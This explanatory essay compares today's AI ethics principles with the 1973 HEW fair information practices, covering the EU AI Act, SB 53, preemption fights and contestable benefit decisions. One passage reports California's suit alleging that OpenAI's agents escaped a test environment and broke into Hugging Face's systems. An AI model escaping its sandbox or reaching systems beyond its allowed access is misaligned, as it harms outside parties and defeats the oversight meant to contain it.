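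- **High-risk systems.** The Omnibus postponed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The postponed rules would help our claimant most. A system that helps a European authority decide who is eligible for benefits counts as high-risk. Its developer will have to check the data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The authority will have to assign trained staff to oversee it. The claimant will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her.

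One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Companies also objected to the cost, which the Commission puts at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time." Supporters of the rules could agree with the second point, since the Omnibus changed the dates far more than the duties.

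National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Fines for banned uses go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of 4% of turnover under the GDPR. Most other violations, and those by developers of general-purpose models, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a welfare agency may face much smaller fines.

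Under the EU's AI Act, a person can complain to a national authority but has no right to compensation like the one in the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A claimant whose benefits stop because of a faulty system would have to rely on the GDPR or national law to recover any money.

### Company promises and California's SB 53

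Google's AI principles were among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied. Google published them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition over AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, a much vaguer commitment than a refusal to build weapons.

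Nobody could have stopped Google from dropping its pledge not to build weapons, because the old principles bound only Google, and Google could rewrite them. If it had built weapons while the pledge was still on its website, the FTC might have been able to treat that as deception. But openly withdrawing a promise about future conduct is not deception. Notice and choice left the same gap in privacy policies.

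From 2023 the leading AI developers also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take if they find any. These too were voluntary until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Each must also publish a report with each new model, notify the state of serious safety incidents (generally within 15 days), and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The attorney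 general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Members of the public can't sue, but employees can if the company retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

This is stricter than the FTC's usual approach, because California can seek a penalty for the first broken promise. But SB 53 mostly lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google did roughly this with its weapons pledge, though no law required it to publish or explain the change. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold that brings a developer under the law.

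California has since tried another approach. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta relies on public nuisance, a long-standing ground for suing over conduct that endangers the public, and alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Neither argument depends on SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

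### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress could still preempt, or override, SB 53 and other state AI laws, but as of December 2026 it has not done so. In 2025 the Senate defeated a ten-year moratorium on such laws, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

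An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a statute from Congress or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the December order. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026) describes a separate court fight over Colorado's AI law.

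On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed attempt at a bargain, a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. SB 53 doesn't require regular audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. One safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

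Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but not to end the patchwork of state laws. For now, those laws bind AI companies except where a court has blocked them.

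## The arguments for and against the comparison

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) connects the 1973 HEW report with AI through the history of computers. It includes a short history by Susan Landau, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts, and Jim Dempsey, who teaches technology law at Berkeley and served on the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The history begins in the 1960s, when IBM's mainframes let banks calculate for themselves how likely a borrower was to default, which gave them an advantage over customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the HEW report and the Privacy Act followed, while the Supreme Court strengthened people's right to a hearing when government decides against them.

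Dempsey and Landau think AI has created a new imbalance of the same kind. They argue that a right can exist in law and be useless in practice, depending on how the computer system is designed. They don't conclude that the FIPPs succeeded or failed. Dempsey's slides from about 2019, *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, also list the principles of transparency, safety, privacy and fairness alongside tools for carrying them out, such as audits, staff training and redress.

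### What makes a decision contestable

In January 2024 Dempsey and Landau held a two-day workshop with Ece Kamar of Microsoft and Steven Bellovin of Columbia University on contestability, which they define as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. The organizers invited the main AI developers, who didn't come. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter account by Landau and Dempsey, describes a participant with severe physical disabilities who had struggled to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment of people's needs.

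Suppose the county welfare agency from the earlier sections acts on its AI system's fraud warning and cuts the claimant's payments. The Privacy Act and the White House's rules for federal agencies don't bind a county, but the Constitution does. The Fourteenth Amendment bars state and local governments from taking a person's property without due process of law. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare, the Supreme Court has counted many benefits as property. The claimant therefore has a right to notice and a chance to be heard. Courts decide what other safeguards she should get by weighing her interest in the money, the risk of a mistake, the likely value of those safeguards, and the burden on the government.

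Landau and colleagues recommend that an agency tell the person affected that an automated system played a part in the decision, and explain enough for her to know what evidence to bring. A letter saying only that "the system found a discrepancy" would give her nothing to dispute. If the system matched her to wages from an employer she has never worked for, the letter should name the employer.

The agency must also be able to reproduce the decision, so it has to keep her data and the version of the software it used. If a contractor built the system, the contract should stop the contractor from withholding information she needs by calling it a trade secret. At the hearing, she must be able to raise anything that matters under the law, even if the software doesn't account for it. If the benefit rules let her deduct childcare costs but the programmers left out that deduction, the hearing officer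 still has to apply it.

The same requirements should apply when the software only advises an official. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. If the officer rejects someone who scores 580, the algorithm has in effect made the decision.

Existing law has already produced some of these results. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly matched more than 19,000 food assistance recipients to outstanding arrest warrants. The state automatically disqualified them and sent vague notices. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the notices denied them due process. In Idaho, a court ordered the state to disclose its formula for Medicaid payments, and the state agreed in a settlement to develop a more transparent one. But courts don't always require disclosure. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let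 judges consider a secret formula's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided they received a warning about its limits.

These cases needed lawyers, whom most people on benefits can't afford. A hearing also examines one decision at a time, so a fault that affects thousands of people may look like an isolated mistake. Landau and colleagues want agencies to consult the public before adopting a system, monitor how many people challenge its decisions, and be ready to abandon it. These steps would help, but the group's 17 recommendations are only advice. The group asked the government to make contestability binding by building on President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

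### The 1973 report as a model

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the optimistic comparison in *Fair AI Practices*, published in Communications of the ACM in October 2022. He found the similarities between the HEW report and the new Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights "striking". Both followed academic warnings, news reports of abuse and congressional hearings, and both centered on five principles. Rotenberg thought the Blueprint could become the foundation of American AI policy.

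The matching number of principles means little. Rotenberg's better argument is that neither document created any rights and both depended on others to act. Anyone who dismissed the Blueprint for its lack of legal force would have had to dismiss the HEW report too, even though that report soon led to the Privacy Act.

The Blueprint also had an early effect on the White House's instructions to federal agencies. The next president soon replaced those instructions, whereas federal workers could still use the Privacy Act against DOGE half a century after Congress passed it.

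Europe's experience is better evidence that voluntary principles prepare the way for law. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, notes that the EU's ethics guidelines came before its AI Act and calls such principles a "temporary way station". But Yilma doesn't think this is the usual pattern. Britain issued a white paper with non-binding guidance, about a dozen African countries have published AI strategies, and in most of the world no AI statute has followed. It is also unclear how much campaign groups' principles have influenced any legislation. The European case may mainly show that principles are useful to a legislature that already wants to act.

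### The 1973 report as a warning

The pessimistic comparison combines three claims:

- AI principles are converging on a common list, as privacy principles did.
- Lawmakers tend to adopt the parts of such a list that cost companies and government agencies least.
- Without an enforcer, even these duties turn into duties to disclose.

If all three are true, we should expect AI principles to end up like notice and choice, with companies free to do almost anything they describe in a document.

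AI principles have converged in name. In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues trace most of the principles in the Harvard survey to human rights law and the FIPPs. The surveys found much less agreement about what the principles require, but this disagreement hardly weakens the warning. Yilma points out that without an accepted set of principles, AI companies can choose which ones to build into their products or lobby for, and can define fairness to suit themselves.

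Nicole Ozer, who founded the technology program at the ACLU of Northern California, offers historical evidence that lawmakers choose the less demanding principles. Her *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (2025) argues that procedural safeguards displaced stronger limits in the 1970s. In November 1972, 62.9% of California's voters approved a constitutional right to privacy that applied to both government and business and was meant to stop them from stockpiling unnecessary information. Arthur Miller, who later served on the HEW committee, had argued in 1968 that organizations shouldn't collect some kinds of sensitive data at all. Other committee members wanted limits on collection too, but the committee settled for procedures. Ozer thinks "history is replaying" as companies promise that AI will benefit everyone while opposing substantive rules.

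Ozer is right that stronger limits had support. *A More Perfect Privacy* (Citron, 2024) describes bipartisan bills from the same period that would have placed procedural and substantive restrictions on an FBI computer system linking federal, state and local agencies. It is harder to show that the procedural safeguards caused the stronger limits to fail. Ozer also blames the War on Drugs and the influence of Alan Westin, and acknowledges that no transcripts survive to explain the committee's final choice. California's stronger right was also weakened in 1994, when the state's Supreme Court made people prove several additional things before they could rely on it.

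Recent AI laws provide more direct evidence. In March 2024, Landau and colleagues counted twelve states with laws on automated "profiling". These laws generally let consumers opt out of profiling for important decisions, but none let them challenge a decision's accuracy. Two months later, Minnesota passed a law that included a version of that right. The EU's AI Act provides evidence for both sides. Legislators postponed its expensive duties for high-risk systems but not most of its transparency rules. However, its outright bans were among the first provisions to apply, so lawmakers can evidently impose substantive limits, at least on practices that few companies want to defend.

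Privacy scholar Hartzog and colleagues give the most developed account of how duties turn into disclosures. They call four popular approaches to AI "half measures": transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics, and individual control. A 2023 California law, for example, requires the state to inventory its high-risk automated systems and describe the measures "in place, if any" against bias and other risks. An agency with no such measures can comply by reporting that it has none.

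They criticize all four approaches, but regard transparency and reducing bias as foundations for stronger rules. They consider self-imposed ethics ineffective because companies tend to renounce practices they didn't plan to profit from anyway. They also warn that making a system less biased can make it more attractive to people who would abuse it. For example, a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is a better tool for surveillance. Their alternatives include duties of loyalty and care toward the people affected, rules about design, and bans on the most dangerous uses.

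The claim that ethical principles can delay legislation is less convincing. Principles may give the impression that somebody is dealing with a problem, but the HEW report and the EU's guidelines both came shortly before laws. Whether principles delay legislation probably depends on who publishes them. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to present its principles as a substitute for legislation, but a government committee recommending a statute does not.

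Jason Hong, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the problem to incentives in an article for Communications of the ACM. The web industry created P3P, a browser-readable format for privacy policies, and Do Not Track, a signal asking websites not to follow a user. Both failed. Advertisers wanted as much data as they could get, and nobody could penalize a company that ignored the standards. Hong found legislation and fines the most effective remedy, followed by the rules of smartphone app stores, which Apple and Google could enforce by removing apps.

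The app stores show that an enforcer doesn't have to be a government, as long as it can impose a serious penalty. Bad publicity sometimes works too. After independent researchers showed that commercial face recognition performed especially badly on dark-skinned women, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others substantially revised their systems or stopped offering them. But outsiders can audit only the systems they have access to, and usually only after release. Our claimant couldn't run such a test on the county's fraud software. Hong expects fairness in AI to ultimately need legislation as well, partly because AI has no central app store.

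### A law that people can enforce

Like notice and choice, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 consists largely of duties about information, which makes it a useful contrast. The ALI Adviser's *Data Privacy* lists it among the federal laws that express the FIPPs, although it is three years older than the HEW report. A credit bureau must show people their files, investigate disputed entries, and delete those it can't verify. A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must tell the applicant and name the bureau that supplied it. Rejected applicants therefore learn that a record has harmed them, which the HEW committee's plan could not ensure.

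People can also sue. A bureau that breaks the law carelessly owes damages for the harm, and one that breaks it willfully can owe $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, plus punitive damages. In either case, the bureau may have to pay the legal fees of a person who wins.

A case against the credit bureau TransUnion shows the difference between a legal requirement of accuracy and a voluntary principle, which would not have exposed the company to damages. TransUnion sold lenders warnings that a customer might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business, but its software compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people after a car dealer refused to sell to him because of a false match, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

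But in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had suffered enough harm to claim damages over the false matches. Even when Congress creates a right to sue, it can't guarantee that everyone whose record is wrong will be able to use it.

The law also didn't make credit reports reliable. Ozer reports that the HEW committee was already hearing concerns in the early 1970s that the Act's notice-and-disclosure approach was failing to protect privacy. In an FTC study of 1,001 consumers four decades later, about one in five got a bureau to correct an error by disputing it. So the right to a correction worked for many people, but the bureaus were still making a lot of mistakes. The Act also lets bureaus collect most of the data they want, and the lawsuits that enforced its duties did not broaden them.

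### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the two sets of principles are too different to compare. The HEW committee wrote one short list of fairly concrete duties, whereas hundreds of organizations have published AI principles, many of them abstract. Checking whether an algorithm is "fair" is much harder than checking whether an agency let someone see a file. Hartzog and colleagues note that even choosing a mathematical definition of fairness is a political decision.

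The reply is that the FIPPs also needed a lot of work before anyone could apply them. "Reasonable precautions" against misuse is vague, and the committee followed its five principles with pages of specific requirements. Landau and colleagues also give specific requirements for contestability, including keeping old versions of the software. This answers the objection for principles such as transparency and human review, but not for fairness, since experts can't write detailed requirements until a legislature has decided which kind of fairness it wants.

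The comparison also seems to miss harms that have no individual complainant. In a Stanford white paper, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that privacy laws built on the FIPPs are insufficient for AI because individual rights over data can't address harms to society as a whole. The county's fraud system was trained on thousands of other people's records, so our claimant can correct every line of her own file without changing what the system learned about people like her. And if an AI system helped someone cause a catastrophe, a right to appeal would be of no use to the victims.

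The FIPPs' reliance on individual complaints is a serious limit on them as a model for AI. The HEW committee included some duties that don't depend on a complaint, such as publishing notices about each system and keeping data reliable. Landau and colleagues likewise want the public notified early enough to challenge a whole system before it harms many people. But somebody has to act on the public's behalf, and the committee decided against creating a general regulator. California's attorney general is now trying to fill that role in the suit against OpenAI, which doesn't depend on any one person's data or loss.

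Yilma looks to a different precedent, the "internet bills of rights" that campaigners, companies and governments published over the past two decades. Many appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and allied intelligence agencies in 2013. One, from the free-expression group Article 19, included a right to encryption and a "right to hack". Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, called for a digital Magna Carta, which led to a nine-principle Contract for the Web in 2019. With a few exceptions, such as a Brazilian law of 2014, these documents had little effect, and interest in them faded.

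They resemble AI principles more closely than the HEW report does, because many unconnected organizations wrote them, often without building on one another's work. Yilma thinks AI principles could suffer the same fate unless a lasting institution such as UNESCO or the OECD develops them. There are already signs of fatigue. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch listed 173 sets of AI guidelines in January 2024, having added only six since April 2020. Yilma cautions that the list isn't definitive.

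This is no reason to discard the 1973 comparison, because the FIPPs had the institutional support that Yilma recommends, first from the OECD and then from the EU. The internet bills of rights show what tends to happen without that support, so both precedents suggest that AI principles need it.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, objects to the goal itself. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that societies greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then bad laws, and finds this pattern in reactions to the printing press, the elevator and comic books. He argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that large companies help write the rules and can use them to keep out competitors, and that outdated rules are hard to change. He thinks general law on fraud, contracts and injuries can handle most of the problems AI creates.

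Dickinson has good reason to worry. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The Privacy Act also shows the danger of outdated rules, since its "system of records" test made more sense in 1974 than it does now. The Michigan food assistance case succeeded under a constitutional guarantee that long predates computers.

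But general law works best for people who know what happened to them and have lost enough to justify a lawsuit. A job applicant screened out by an algorithm is unlikely to sue unless a specific law, like the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes the company reveal what counted against them.

Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes necessary, but wants them to be "rare, modest, and general". A right to understandable reasons and human review for important automated decisions could meet that standard without defining AI. Landau and colleagues wrote their recommendations to cover any automated system, partly because they expect many agencies to keep using software much simpler than AI for at least another decade.
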